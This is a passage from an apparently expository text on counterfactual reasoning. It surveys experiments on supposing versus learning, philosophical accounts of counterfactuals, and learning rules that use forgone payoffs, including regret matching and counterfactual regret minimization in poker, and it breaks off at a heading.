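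*Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments with students at Princeton. In the first, 40 students looked briefly at decks of 20 cards. Each card had a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. Each student then drew a card at random. One group saw half of the card, such as a green square, and estimated the probability that the other half showed, for example, a dog. The other group, also 20 students, saw neither half and estimated the probability of a dog supposing that the card was green.

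The two groups gave almost the same average estimate, 0.50 after learning and 0.49 when supposing. But the students who learned were off by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.16 for those who supposed. In the second experiment, which used 40 new students and different decks, the average errors were 0.13 for learning and 0.21 for supposing. These large differences in accuracy do not show that supposing moved people's estimates less than learning did. The students who supposed gave more extreme estimates than those who learned in the first experiment, and less extreme ones in the second.

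The evidence that supposing has less effect comes from the third experiment, in which 60 students judged whether Bill Clinton had won or lost particular states in the 1992 US presidential election. One group of 20 learned from a website that he had won or lost one state, and estimated the probability of the same result in another. A second group only supposed the result in the first state, and a third received no information about it. The average estimates were 0.64 for the students who learned the result, 0.53 for those who supposed it and 0.51 for those with no information. The difference between learning and supposing was about one standard deviation (d = 0.99). The difference between supposing and having no information could have been due to chance.

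Zhao and colleagues suggest that the students who supposed the election result may have been unable to imagine what they would think if they believed it. This is plausible, but each group had only 20 people. The students who learned the result also watched the experimenter look it up, which may have made them pay more attention to it.

*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) found a similar effect in a larger online experiment. The 450 participants, 150 in each of three groups, knew how many blue and orange balls were in each of two bags. A computer chose one of the bags at random and drew a ball from it, and the participants estimated the probability that it had chosen each bag. They did this ten times, with a different mix of balls each time.

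The first group saw the ball's colour before estimating. The second group did not see it, and gave estimates for one colour that the experimenters asked them to imagine. The third group also answered before seeing the ball, but gave estimates for both colours on the same screen. The correct answer for a given colour is the same in all three groups.

Participants who saw the ball were wrong by an average of 7.2 percentage points. Imagining one colour increased this error by 4.0 points, and considering both colours increased it by 2.4. Aina and colleagues had asked 38 academic economists to predict how participants who considered both colours would compare with those who saw the ball. Only one expected those who considered both colours to be less accurate.

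People also responded too weakly to the evidence. If bag A is λ times as likely as bag B to produce a blue ball, a blue ball should make the odds in favour of A equal to λ. Aina and colleagues modelled people's odds as λ^α and estimated α, which is 1 for a correct reasoner. The estimates were 0.76 for people who saw the ball, 0.70 for those who considered both colours and 0.63 for those who imagined one colour. Only the difference between 0.76 and 0.63 was statistically significant. With an α of 0.63, evidence that should produce odds of 4 to 1 produces only about 2.4 to 1.

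Considering both colours helped when they were equally informative, for example when one bag was 70% blue and the other 70% orange. Participants in the third group were then about as accurate as those who had seen the ball. When one colour was more informative, considering both did not help, and participants tended to respond as if the colours were equally informative.

Neither study tested what people infer from suppositions they take to be false. Participants thought the card might well be green or the ball might well be blue. Aina and colleagues distinguish such reasoning from counterfactual thinking, which they describe as imagining a past event turning out differently. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how well people reason about actions they have ruled out.

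They apply more directly to Maya's earlier decision about whether to consult her colleague. Aina and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a test. The doctor has to anticipate what she would conclude from each result, and if she underestimates how much she would learn, she will order too few tests. Maya likewise has to anticipate what she would conclude if her colleague predicted a refusal. Before they speak, she thinks there is an even chance that something is wrong, and a prediction of refusal is 4.8 times as likely if something is wrong as if nothing is. If she responded to an imagined prediction with an α of 0.63, she would expect her credence that something is wrong to rise to 0.73 instead of 0.83. She would then expect a job search to be worth only about 0.3 after such a prediction, when it would really be worth 1.3, and she might decide that her colleague's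 opinion was not worth asking for.

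## Whether counterfactual beliefs improve predictions

The colleague's remark helped Maya because it was new evidence. Often nobody tells us what would have happened, so we infer it from what we have already seen. Suppose Maya concludes from her own observations that her manager would have refused her a raise. Can she use this conclusion to predict what he will do next?

Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), in *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals*, argue that counterfactual beliefs would not improve a person's predictions if she had already taken full account of her observations. Their argument relies on a model of how people form beliefs about histories that did not happen.

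### Hypotheses that fit two histories

The model comes from Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's *Dynamics of Inductive Inference in a Unified Framework* (2011). In each period, a reasoner sees the circumstances, predicts an outcome, and then sees the actual outcome. A history is the record of circumstances and outcomes so far. A hypothesis is any set of complete courses of events, such as all those in which Maya's manager refuses every request. The reasoner gives each hypothesis a weight and drops it if her observations refute it. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler compare this to a panel of experts in which anyone who makes a wrong prediction has to leave the room. The reasoner considers an outcome more likely when the remaining hypotheses that predict it have more total weight.

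To form a belief about a history that did not happen, the reasoner uses the hypotheses that fit both that history and the actual one. Let h be the actual history, h′ the alternative, and [h] the set of all complete courses of events that begin with h. A hypothesis A supports outcome y in the alternative history if

A ∩ [h] ≠ ∅, A ∩ [h′] ≠ ∅, and y comes next in every member of A ∩ [h′]

The sign ∩ means the overlap of two sets, and ∅ is the empty set. The conditions require that the actual history has not refuted A, that A also allows the alternative history, and that A predicts y in that alternative history.

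Di Tillio and colleagues apply the model to the question of what would have happened if someone had put her hand in a fire for several seconds. She never did, but the rule "objects put in the fire burn" has held in every test and every similar case supports it, so the model assigns practically all the weight to a burn. They also apply it to the question of what would have happened if there had been no gravity. People can invent many rules about such a world, but nobody has tested them and there are no similar cases, so the model gives no useful answer.

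People can disagree about what would have happened if the US government had rescued the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. One hypothesis is that confidence returns whenever a government rescues all the large institutions. Another is that governments tend to rescue a few institutions and then face a crisis anyway. Both could fit what actually happened, but the first suggests that a rescue would have restored confidence, and the second that a crisis would have come anyway. A person's belief about the rescue depends on how much weight they give each hypothesis.

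### Changing one's mind after the choice

Beliefs about actions not taken can change long after the choice. In an example from Di Tillio and colleagues, John studies for an exam instead of going to a party, and at first we may not know whether he would have passed if he had gone to the party. When we learn that he failed, we become more confident that he would also have failed if he had gone, because his failure rules out the possibility that he would have passed either way.

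Maya's beliefs can change in the same way. Suppose that in March she decides not to ask for a raise. In April her colleague Tom, who has the same job, asks for one. In June Maya plans to ask her manager to pay for a training course. She gives weight to four hypotheses about how the manager responds.

| Hypothesis | Weight | A raise for Maya in March | A raise for Tom in April | Training for Maya in June |
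|---|---|---|---|---|
| He refuses everything | 3 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| He pays only for training | 2 | Refuses | Refuses | Agrees |
| He gives only raises | 1 | Agrees | Agrees | Refuses |
| He agrees to everything | 4 | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |

Her silence in March is consistent with all of these hypotheses. Those implying that he would have refused her a raise and those implying that he would have agreed each have a total weight of 5, so she has no opinion either way. The hypotheses implying that he will pay for the training outweigh the others by 6 to 4, so she expects him to pay.

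In April he refuses Tom, which rules out "he gives only raises" and "he agrees to everything". Both remaining hypotheses imply that he would have refused Maya in March, so she is now certain of this, although she decided not to ask him then. She also changes her prediction about the training and now puts the odds of a refusal at 3 to 2.

### Why adding the conclusion changes nothing

Maya might try to learn more by treating the imagined refusal in March as if she had observed it. That refusal would count against "he gives only raises" and "he agrees to everything", but Tom's experience has already refuted both. She still gives odds of 3 to 2 that he will refuse to pay for the training.

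Di Tillio and colleagues prove that this always happens when a reasoner is certain of the counterfactual. The proof is short.

1. Maya's predictions depend only on the weights of the hypotheses that her data have not refuted. A new item of data can therefore change a prediction only by removing a hypothesis that has some weight.
2. Adding "he refused me in March" would remove only hypotheses that imply he would have agreed in March.
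3. If any such hypothesis had survived the actual history and had some weight, Maya would not have been certain that he would have refused.
4. So every hypothesis that the addition removes has either no weight or already been refuted, and her predictions stay the same.

The hypothesis "He always pays for training" leaves the March question open because it is compatible with either answer about a raise. In the paper's verbal description, the reasoner keeps hypotheses that are consistent with her counterfactual conclusion, which would include this one. But the paper's formula keeps a hypothesis only if the hypothesis guarantees the conclusion or rules out the alternative history. The formula would therefore remove this hypothesis and could change her prediction about the course. The proof works if we follow the verbal description, as the four steps do.

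Di Tillio and colleagues compare their result to a theorem in logic that Gerhard Gentzen published in the 1930s. Anyone who uses a lemma to prove a theorem could also have proved the theorem directly from whatever they used to prove the lemma. Like the lemma, Maya's counterfactual may be a convenient step, but everything she can infer from it already follows from her hypotheses and observations.

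Treating a likely counterfactual as certain can reverse a sound prediction. Suppose Maya also gives a weight of 2 to the hypothesis that her manager likes her best, and would give her a raise and pay for her training but refuse Tom a raise. After April, she thinks the manager would probably have refused her a raise in March, by 5 to 2, but expects him to pay for the training, by 4 to 3. If she recorded the refusal as a fact, she would have to drop the new hypothesis and would then expect him not to pay.

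She can avoid this by considering both possible answers and weighting them by how likely they are. If he would have refused her a raise, the probability that he pays for the training is 2/5, and if he would have agreed, it is 1. The average is

(5/7 × 2/5) + (2/7 × 1) = 4/7

which is the probability she started with. Di Tillio and colleagues expect this to hold generally under reasonable assumptions.

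### An agent who considers only complete worlds

Maya can use her hypotheses to judge what her manager would have said in March because each one covers many courses of events, including some in which she asks for a raise and some in which she doesn't. Suppose she instead gave weight only to hypotheses that each describe one complete course of events. One might be that she keeps quiet in March, and her manager refuses Tom in April and pays for her training in June. Once she keeps quiet, she has to drop every hypothesis in which she asks. The remaining ones include no response to a request in March, so she has no belief about what he would have said.

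Gilboa and colleagues show that giving weight only to complete courses of events is equivalent to ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Di Tillio and colleagues therefore conclude that "a Bayesian agent has nothing to say about counterfactual questions".

This is a smaller problem for Bayesians than it sounds, because Maya can have both Bayesian credences and counterfactual beliefs if she adds conditional chances, or something similar, to her list of complete courses of events and their probabilities. The list does not include the chances that he would refuse if she asked in each of three situations, which she also used to reach 0.58 earlier. Di Tillio and colleagues note that some theorists add lexicographic probabilities, a ranked series of probability distributions in which a lower one applies when those above it give an event probability zero.

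### Why people might use counterfactuals anyway

If counterfactuals add nothing to our predictions, why do we use them so often? Di Tillio and colleagues suggest three explanations.

One explanation for counterfactual beliefs is that they are left over from earlier decisions, as Maya's opinion about asking is. On this explanation, her belief is no longer useful and could "just as well fade away from memory". That may be true of someone who remembers everything else, as the reasoner in the model does. But if Maya forgets what happened to Tom and remembers only that her manager would have refused her, this belief preserves information she would otherwise have lost.

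Another explanation is that people add assumptions when they decide what would have happened. Statisticians do this when some of their data are missing. If a few people in a survey leave out their income, a statistician may estimate it from the incomes of similar people and use the estimates in further calculations. She is assuming that similar people have similar incomes, which may not follow from her original model. When data are scarce, the added assumption can improve her predictions. The proof covers only conclusions that follow from the reasoner's own hypotheses, so it does not rule out this improvement, and it does not apply to testimony like the remark by Maya's colleague.

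Added assumptions can also make predictions worse. Di Tillio and colleagues suspect that people sometimes form beliefs about what would have happened to suit their political opinions, then cite those beliefs as support. Someone who already opposes bailouts might conclude that rescuing Lehman would have failed, and count this as another failed bailout.

The remaining explanation is that people are not logically omniscient. The reasoner in the proof has every hypothesis in mind from the start and never overlooks what follows from them. A real person may think of a hypothesis only when she considers a particular case. As Maya imagines asking for a raise in March, it might occur to her that her manager would have had to consult the finance director, who dislikes raises but likes training. This hypothesis fits everything she has seen. If she gives it a weight of 2 and adds it to the original four,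 she now expects her manager to agree to the training, by a total weight of 4 to 3.

Imagining a refusal led her to a hypothesis she had overlooked, though recording the imaginary refusal would not have helped her. Actual events can also bring overlooked hypotheses to mind. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of someone who had never imagined terrorists flying airliners into buildings before September 11, 2001. They prove that weights fixed at the start could reproduce any changes a reasoner later makes to her weights in response to events. But she cannot choose such weights for hypotheses she has not thought of.

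Di Tillio and colleagues add that people can use counterfactuals to check the weights they already have. If Maya's weights implied that her manager would have given a raise to someone who insulted him, she would probably decide the weights were wrong. This may best explain why people spend so much time discussing what would have happened, although the model does not show how often such discussions improve predictions.

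### Rewinding to a branchpoint

The philosopher Alison Fernandes agrees that people can make predictions without counterfactuals, but thinks counterfactuals help them decide what evidence to look for. *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* (Fernandes 2024) bases a method for evaluating counterfactuals on this use. To assess "if A were so, C would be so", we imagine rewinding the universe to a branchpoint, a time when A might easily have happened or not happened. The branchpoint is the time, no later than A itself, when the chance of A was closest to 0.5. If several times are equally close, we choose the latest.

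We then hold fixed the history of the world up to the branchpoint, which Fernandes calls Prior. In general this includes only large-scale facts, not the positions of individual molecules. The chance of C is

P(C | A and Prior)

Strictly, the counterfactual is "if A were true, C would have a chance of P(C | A and Prior)". Fernandes treats the simpler "if A were true, C would be true" as roughly true when this chance is very high. To find out whether A makes a difference to C, we compare this chance with P(C | not A and Prior).

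In one example, Hamish is deciding whether to drink some wine. The branchpoint probably comes while he is making up his mind. Suppose that, given everything up to then, the chance of a headache is 0.9 if he drinks the wine and 0.1 if he doesn't. Then it is roughly true that he would get a headache if he drank it, and drinking it would make a large difference to his chance of getting one.

In another example, your friend Clare has met you at a café as planned. If she had failed to arrive, you would probably have received a message explaining why, because something would have gone wrong. Fernandes therefore backtracks to a time before the mishap, perhaps hours earlier when Clare might have slipped in the bath. On Lewis's account, the past stays as it was for as long as possible, which could mean that Clare walks to the café and then inexplicably swerves past it.

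Suppose that at the branchpoint the chance that Clare fails to arrive is 0.5, and that the chance of a mishap is 0.9 if she fails to arrive and 0.1 if she arrives. The overall chance of a mishap is then 0.5. If a mishap occurred, the chance that Clare had failed to arrive would be 0.45 divided by 0.5, or 0.9, the same as the chance of a mishap if she failed to arrive. We can therefore infer a probable mishap from her absence, or her probable absence from a mishap.

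The rule about 0.5 can send us back too far. If Clare is very reliable, the chance that she would fail to arrive may never have been above 0.05 after she agreed to come. It may have been closest to 0.5 a week earlier, while she was deciding whether to accept your invitation. If we rewind to that point, the most likely reason for her absence is that she declined, and you would not have received a message. Fernandes could reply that "failing to meet you" implies that you had an arrangement, since she allows context to determine which event the antecedent refers to. But then context helps determine how far back we go, which she wants the chances to determine.

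### What to look for, and what to do

You already know that Clare arrived and nothing happened to her, but the counterfactual is useful because similar relations hold for other people. In Fernandes's examples, if you know only that Georg hasn't arrived, you can infer that he has probably had a mishap. If you know that Darcy has had a mishap, you can infer that she may well not arrive. If you are worried about Evelyn and don't know whether she has arrived or had a mishap, you can find out more by checking whether she is at the café. None of this works for Benedict, who is careless about appointments and often fails to turn up for no particular reason.

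This is compatible with the proof by Di Tillio and colleagues. If you already give enough weight to the hypothesis that reliable friends who miss appointments have usually had a mishap, you can work out what to infer about Georg and whether to check on Evelyn without thinking about Clare. Fernandes accepts that conditional probabilities would be enough.

Fernandes disagrees with Edgington, who considers counterfactuals indispensable for reasoning about what actually happened. Suppose an investigator finds unexpectedly long tyre tracks and wants to know how fast the car was going. The chance that the tracks are long is now 1, whatever the car's speed was. Edgington and the philosopher Chris Dorst argue that the investigator has to consider how long the tracks would have been if the car had been going at a different speed. Fernandes replies that the investigator can temporarily leave the tracks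 out of what she knows, estimate how likely long tracks were at each speed, and apply Bayes' theorem. The practical difference is small, since both approaches require the investigator to set aside what she knows about the tracks.

Fernandes insists more strongly that we should not expect to learn from these counterfactuals what we can control. Suppose you are an extremely reliable fly-swatter, who decides to swat exactly when there is a fly in front of you. There is a fly, and you decide to swat it. The branchpoint is before the fly arrived, because your decision was hardly in doubt after that. According to her method, if you had not decided to swat, there would have been no fly. That counterfactual is useful to someone who can see you but not the fly, even though you can't get rid of a fly by deciding not to swat it.

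Maya could make the same mistake. If she would ask only after hearing good news about the budget, the branchpoint might come before the finance department decided whether to impose a freeze. Her asking would then be a sign that it had decided against one, so the method would make a refusal look less likely. Like her 0.38, that figure would be wrong for her own decision. Hamish can safely use the method because he is deciding at the branchpoint. Fernandes thinks deliberation usually happens at the branchpoint, and recommends a separate account of control for cases where it doesn't.

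### Should we use hindsight?

The main objection to methods like this concerns chance events that happen after the branchpoint. Fernandes rejects the popular verdict that if you decline to bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, you would have won had you bet. She holds that you would have had only a 50% chance of winning, because when you were deciding, nothing had settled how the coin would land. She suspects that we think otherwise because we are used to cases where earlier facts settle the outcome. Phillips, in *Stuck in the closet*, similarly blames "a deterministic mindset", and Loewenstein, in *Morgenbesser's Coin*, argues that we have compelling reason to doubt that you would have won.

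Ahmed, in *Out of the Closet*, offers a different explanation of the intuition. A poker player folds, and a truly random device then deals the cards that would have given him a straight flush. It seems that he would have won if he had stayed in. Ahmed argues that we can conclude this without assuming determinism, because folding had no effect on the cards and so the device would have dealt the same ones anyway. This is a good reply to the claim that the intuition must depend on determinism.

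Ahmed also argues that ignoring hindsight leads to absurd inferences about the past. Suppose a geologist knows that an earthquake happened long ago and wonders whether a nearby volcano had erupted before it. The earthquake had only a 1% chance of happening, whether or not the volcano had erupted. If we assess counterfactuals by earlier chances, she should be 99% confident that if the volcano had erupted, there would have been no earthquake. Since she knows there was one, she should be at least 99% confident that the volcano did not erupt. But she should be just as confident that if the volcano had not erupted, there would have been no earthquake. By the same reasoning, she should be at least 99% confident that it did erupt, which is inconsistent with her being at least 99% confident that it did not.

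Fernandes can avoid this by stating the counterfactual in terms of chances. There would have been a 1% chance of an earthquake whether or not the volcano had erupted, so the earthquake is no evidence about the eruption. Ahmed says his arguments do not affect counterfactuals about chances.

A drawback is that some familiar rules of inference fail for the simpler counterfactuals that Fernandes treats as roughly true. One is modus ponens, which lets us infer C from A and "if A were so, C would be so". In her example, she would very probably be happy if she danced at a ceilidh. She does dance, but someone treads on her toes and she is not happy. The rule Ahmed's geologist used, inferring that A is false because C is false, fails in the same case.

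Ahmed objects that people rely on that rule all the time. They see dry grass and infer that it did not rain, because the grass would have been wet if it had. Fernandes can explain why this usually works. Suppose the probability of rain was 0.3, and the grass had a 5% chance of being dry if it rained and a 90% chance if it did not. After seeing dry grass, the probability that it rained is

(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.02

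Unlike the earthquake, dry grass is much more likely on one hypothesis than on the other.

Hindsight still seems right when we want to know how a particular choice would have turned out. Edgington adds that if someone had told her, for no good reason, that catching the plane that later crashed would kill her, we would be inclined to say they were right. But the crash does not make catching the next plane much more dangerous. Similarly, if an unlikely budget freeze began just after Maya decided not to ask, her manager would have refused her this year, but that is a poor reason to expect him to refuse her next year. Learning rules that use forgone payoffs have to deal with this difference, because they credit an unchosen option with the payoff it would have had on one occasion.

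## Learning from the payoffs of options not chosen

One unlucky year, such as the year of the unexpected budget freeze, should not settle Maya's estimate of what she would gain by asking. In theories of learning, the learner averages across rounds by keeping a score for each option and adjusting the scores after every round. The learner becomes more likely to choose options with higher scores. The theories differ in how they treat the forgone payoff, which is what the learner would have received in a round from an option it didn't choose.

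People can observe some forgone payoffs directly but have to infer others. An investor who sold her shares last month can look up what they are worth today. Maya saw what Tom gained by asking, but she has to infer what she would have gained. An observed forgone payoff is new evidence, so it can improve even an ideal reasoner's predictions, whereas one inferred from existing beliefs cannot.

### How much weight a forgone payoff gets

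In reinforcement models, which come from psychology, people repeat what has paid them well. In belief models, which come from game theory, people predict what others will do from what they did before, and then favour whatever would pay best. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, treat both as special cases of one formula:

N(t) = ρ × N(t − 1) + 1

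A(j, t) = [φ × N(t − 1) × A(j, t − 1) + w × π(j, t)] / N(t)

A(j, t) is the attraction, or score, of option j after round t. π(j, t) is the payoff from j in that round, or the payoff the player would have received from it given what the other players did. The weight w is 1 if the player chose j and δ if she did not, so δ measures how much a forgone payoff counts compared with one she received. The number φ determines how quickly old attractions fade. N(t) measures the player's experience, and ρ determines how quickly it fades. A separate rule turns attractions into choices, usually by making the probability of choosing j proportional to e^(λ × A(j, t)), where a higher λ means the player responds more sharply to differences in attraction.

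Suppose a driver chooses every morning between a bridge and a tunnel, and the better route is the one fewer other drivers take.

| Her route | Most drivers take the bridge | Most drivers take the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 8 | 16 |
| Tunnel | 12 | 4 |

Both routes start with an attraction of 10, N starts at 1, and φ and ρ are both 0.9. She takes the bridge, and so does almost everyone else. She gets 8 and hears on the radio that the tunnel was clear, so she would have got 12 there. N rises to 1.9, and the bridge's attraction becomes (9 + 8) / 1.9, or 8.95. The tunnel's attraction becomes 4.74 if δ is 0, 7.89 if δ is 0.5 and 11.05 if δ is 1. Even though she knows the tunnel was better that day, she comes to prefer it only if δ is above 2/3.

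Reinforcement of chosen actions is the extreme case in which δ and ρ are both 0. N then stays at 1, and the attractions accumulate payoffs instead of averaging them. The bridge's attraction would rise from 10 to 17 and the tunnel's would fall to 9, so a bad morning on the bridge would make her more likely to take it again.

Belief learning is the opposite extreme, in which δ is 1 and ρ equals φ. With these settings, someone who gives forgone payoffs full weight behaves exactly like someone who forecasts what the others will do. Suppose the driver ignores past payoffs and only tracks how likely most drivers are to take the bridge. She starts at 0.75, which makes each route worth 10 to her. After one more morning of bridge traffic, she updates this to (0.9 × 0.75 + 1) / 1.9, or about 0.88. The tunnel is then worth 0.88 × 12 + 0.12 × 4, or about 11.05 if the probabilities are left unrounded.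 The formula gave the same number without using any beliefs about other drivers.

Camerer and Ho fitted the formula to part of the data from three sets of experiments and used it to predict the rest. Their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so a forgone payoff of 12 affected later choices about as much as a received payoff of 6. Estimates of φ were between 0.8 and 1, and those of ρ ranged from 0 to φ. The data generally counted against both pure reinforcement and pure belief models, although belief models did better in some constant-sum games, where one player can gain only if another loses. In the working-paper version, *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (1997), reinforcement models often fit the data used to tune them better than belief models did, but predicted new data less well.

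A group's estimated weight on forgone payoffs can be 0.5 because every player gives them half weight, or because some players ignore them while others give them full weight.

### Where forgone payoffs make a difference

In *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Chong compare the models on seven games. With one set of parameters for all the games, the experience-weighted formula correctly predicted 49% of choices in new data, compared with 46% for a reinforcement model and 40% for a belief model. However, the reinforcement model gave much lower probabilities than the other two to the choices players actually made. Camerer and Ho designed the experience-weighted formula, but its extra parameters give it no automatic advantage on new data.

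The differences are clearest in the beauty contest game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and a prize goes to whoever is closest to some fraction of the average, such as two thirds. Most players win nothing in any given round, so a model in which they learn only from the payoffs they receive predicts almost no change in their choices. Real players move steadily towards zero, and by the fifth round half of them choose numbers from 1 to 10. A loser who sees that 22 won can work out that 22 would have paid her too. Camerer and colleagues calculate that players would have earned 41% more if they had used the experience-weighted formula to predict their opponents, and 7% less if they had used the reinforcement model.

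In another game, giving forgone payoffs full weight makes the predictions worse. Two players each name a price from 80 to 200, and both earn the lower price. The player who named the lower price also gets a bonus of 50, and the other pays a penalty of 50. If you name 80 and your opponent names 100, you earn 130, but you would have earned 149 by naming 99. A belief learner would therefore find 99 more attractive than 80. Real players settle on 80 in the later rounds, and a lower δ explains why. At the estimated δ of 0.63, the forgone 149 counts as only about 94, less than the 130 you received.

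### Regret matching

A player can also use forgone payoffs without keeping a separate score for the payoffs she received. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) describes a rule called regret matching. The regret for an option is how much more it would have paid than the option the player chose, if everyone else had acted as they did. The player then chooses among the options with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret.

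Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, illustrate a simple version of this learning with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a game. You play rock, your opponent plays paper, and you lose a dollar. Paper would have drawn, so your regret for not playing it is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won a dollar, so your regret for not playing it is 1 − (−1) = 2. You choose your next move with probabilities proportional to these regrets, which means scissors with probability 2/3 and paper with probability 1/3. If you then play scissors and lose to rock, you add the new regrets to the old ones.

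| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from game 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability in game 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret from game 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability in game 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Hart and Mas-Colell prove that, whatever your opponents do, using this simple version will in the long run earn you at least as much on average as you would have earned by always playing any one option against the same moves. Neller and Lanctot warn that an opponent who understands the rule could predict which option you favour and exploit it. In rock-paper-scissors, however, the guarantee means that your average loss per game must shrink towards zero. Every move your opponent makes beats one option, loses to another and draws with the third, so at least one of the three would have broken even or better over the whole series.

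Hart and Mas-Colell's main result uses a version that starts from the player's last move. If she last played rock, she calculates how much more she would have earned by playing paper every time she played rock, and she switches to paper with a probability proportional to that regret. She always has some chance of repeating her last move. If everyone follows this rule, the frequencies of the combinations of moves approach the set of correlated equilibria.

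In a correlated equilibrium, players can follow a shared signal, and no player gains by ignoring her part of it. Suppose Monica prefers the cinema and Gary prefers football, but each would rather go with the other than go alone. If they toss a coin and both do what it indicates, neither has a reason to deviate. A Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best response to the others', is the special case in which their choices are independent. Regret matching does not guarantee that play reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Because all the players see the same past moves, their choices can become correlated even without a coin.

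Players need some chance of repeating their last move. Suppose two people meet in a corridor, step to the same side, and both regret it. If both always switched sides, they would block each other forever. With some chance of staying put, one eventually switches while the other does not.

Regret matching relies on the hindsight that Fernandes rejects for coin tosses, since it credits scissors with a win because paper happened to come up. This does little harm when regrets accumulate over many rounds and luck evens out. The rule errs more seriously by holding the other players' moves fixed even when those moves were responses to the learner's own. Suppose you play ten rounds of a game in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. Your opponent cooperates at first and then copies your previous move. You cooperate throughout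 and earn 30. The rule compares this with the 50 you would have earned by always defecting if your opponent had still cooperated every time. But your opponent would have defected from the second round on, and you would have earned only 14.

### Games with hidden information

In poker, players choose several times in a hand without seeing each other's cards. Listing a complete strategy for every possible hand and computing its regret would take far too long. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, in 2007 to avoid this. The program computes regrets separately at each information set, which is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart, such as holding a queen and facing a bet. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) gives the value of an information set I to player i as

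v(I) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) × π(h, z) × u(z)

The sum covers each situation h in I and each ending z that can follow it. The factor π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that the cards and the other players' choices would lead to h if player i did everything she could to get there. The last two factors are the probability of reaching z from h and player i's payoff at z. The regret for an action is the value of I if she always took that action there, minus the value of I under her current strategy. She then uses regret matching at each information set.

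Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, shows why the program leaves out the player's own probability of reaching I. The deck contains a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. Either player can bet another chip, and the other must then match it or fold. Suppose the program always bets when it has a queen. Its strategy still includes folding if it passes with a queen and then faces a bet, but that situation never arises. If the program did pass, its opponent would bet every time with a king and half the time with a jack.

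The opponent is equally likely to have either card, so the weight is 0.5 for a king and 0.25 for a jack. Folding loses one chip, so its value is 0.75 × (−1) = −0.75. Calling loses two chips to a king and wins two from a jack, so its value is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5. The regret for not calling is 0.25, and the program's strategy in this position will be to call next time. If the calculation also multiplied by the program's own probability of passing, which is zero, both values would be 0 and the program would learn nothing about the position.

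The agent in the five-and-ten problem went wrong because its certainty about its own action affected what it thought it would get for taking the other bill. CFR avoids this mistake because it calculates the value of calling from the rules and the opponent's strategy. Once the program calls, the opponent begins to accumulate regret for bluffing with a jack. If the opponent bluffs one time in three, calling and folding are equally good for the program.

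In two-player zero-sum games, where one player wins what the other loses, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. If each player's average regret is at most ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching strategy. According to *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026), the error after T rounds of calculation is proportional to 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The program uses the average because the strategies in individual rounds can keep swinging widely.

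A faster variant, CFR+, resets negative total regrets to zero after every round, so an action that did badly early on can return as soon as it starts to do well. In 2015, researchers used it to essentially solve heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. The game has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which describes it as the first nontrivial game with hidden information that people play competitively to be essentially solved. The programs Libratus and DeepStack later beat professionals at no-limit poker, and ReBeL combined search with learning.

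Later work has extended the method to other games and reduced the computation it needs. *Monopoly Deal* (2025) applies CFR to a card game about property, estimating values from sampled games because the full calculation would be too large. In *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, the program stops before the end of a large game and uses a neural network to estimate the remaining values. In such systems, the payoff of an unchosen action is an estimate and can be wrong.

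*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an alternative to CFR in which programs improve their strategies directly by playing against themselves. One such program, DeepNash, reached the level of human experts at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces.

### When people see what they missed

To study how forgone payoffs affect people, experimenters have them choose repeatedly between two options. With partial feedback, participants see only what their chosen option paid, while with complete feedback they also see what the other would have paid.

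People who see the payoffs of both the option they chose and the one they didn't do not weigh all of this evidence equally. In 2017, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues reported that participants learned more from a chosen option's payoff when it was better than expected, and more from a forgone payoff when it was worse than expected. In both cases, they gave more weight to evidence that they had chosen well. This bias could help explain why people stick with a choice even when they can see the alternative doing better.

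Seeing forgone payoffs can also make people choose worse when their choices affect later rounds. Suppose resting is 3 points more pleasant than exercising on any given day, but each day of exercise makes every later day a little better. Someone who sees both payoffs learns every day that resting is more pleasant that day. In experiments with this structure, information about forgone rewards made people much worse at maximizing their long-term gains. The information was accurate, but it covered only the immediate payoff and left out the effect on later rounds.

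People may also choose differently if they know in advance which outcomes they will see. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) uses a design that separates this effect from a liking for risk. Participants choose between a risky gamble and a safer one. One group will see only the outcome of the gamble they choose, a second will always see the outcome of the risky gamble, and a third will always see the outcome of the safe one. People who know they will see the risky outcome may regret choosing the safe gamble, but if they choose the risky one, they never find out what the safe one would have paid. People who want to avoid regret should therefore prefer whichever gamble they will see regardless of their choice. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues found this pattern in 1996, so avoiding regret can make people take more risk as well as less.

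### "If only" thoughts

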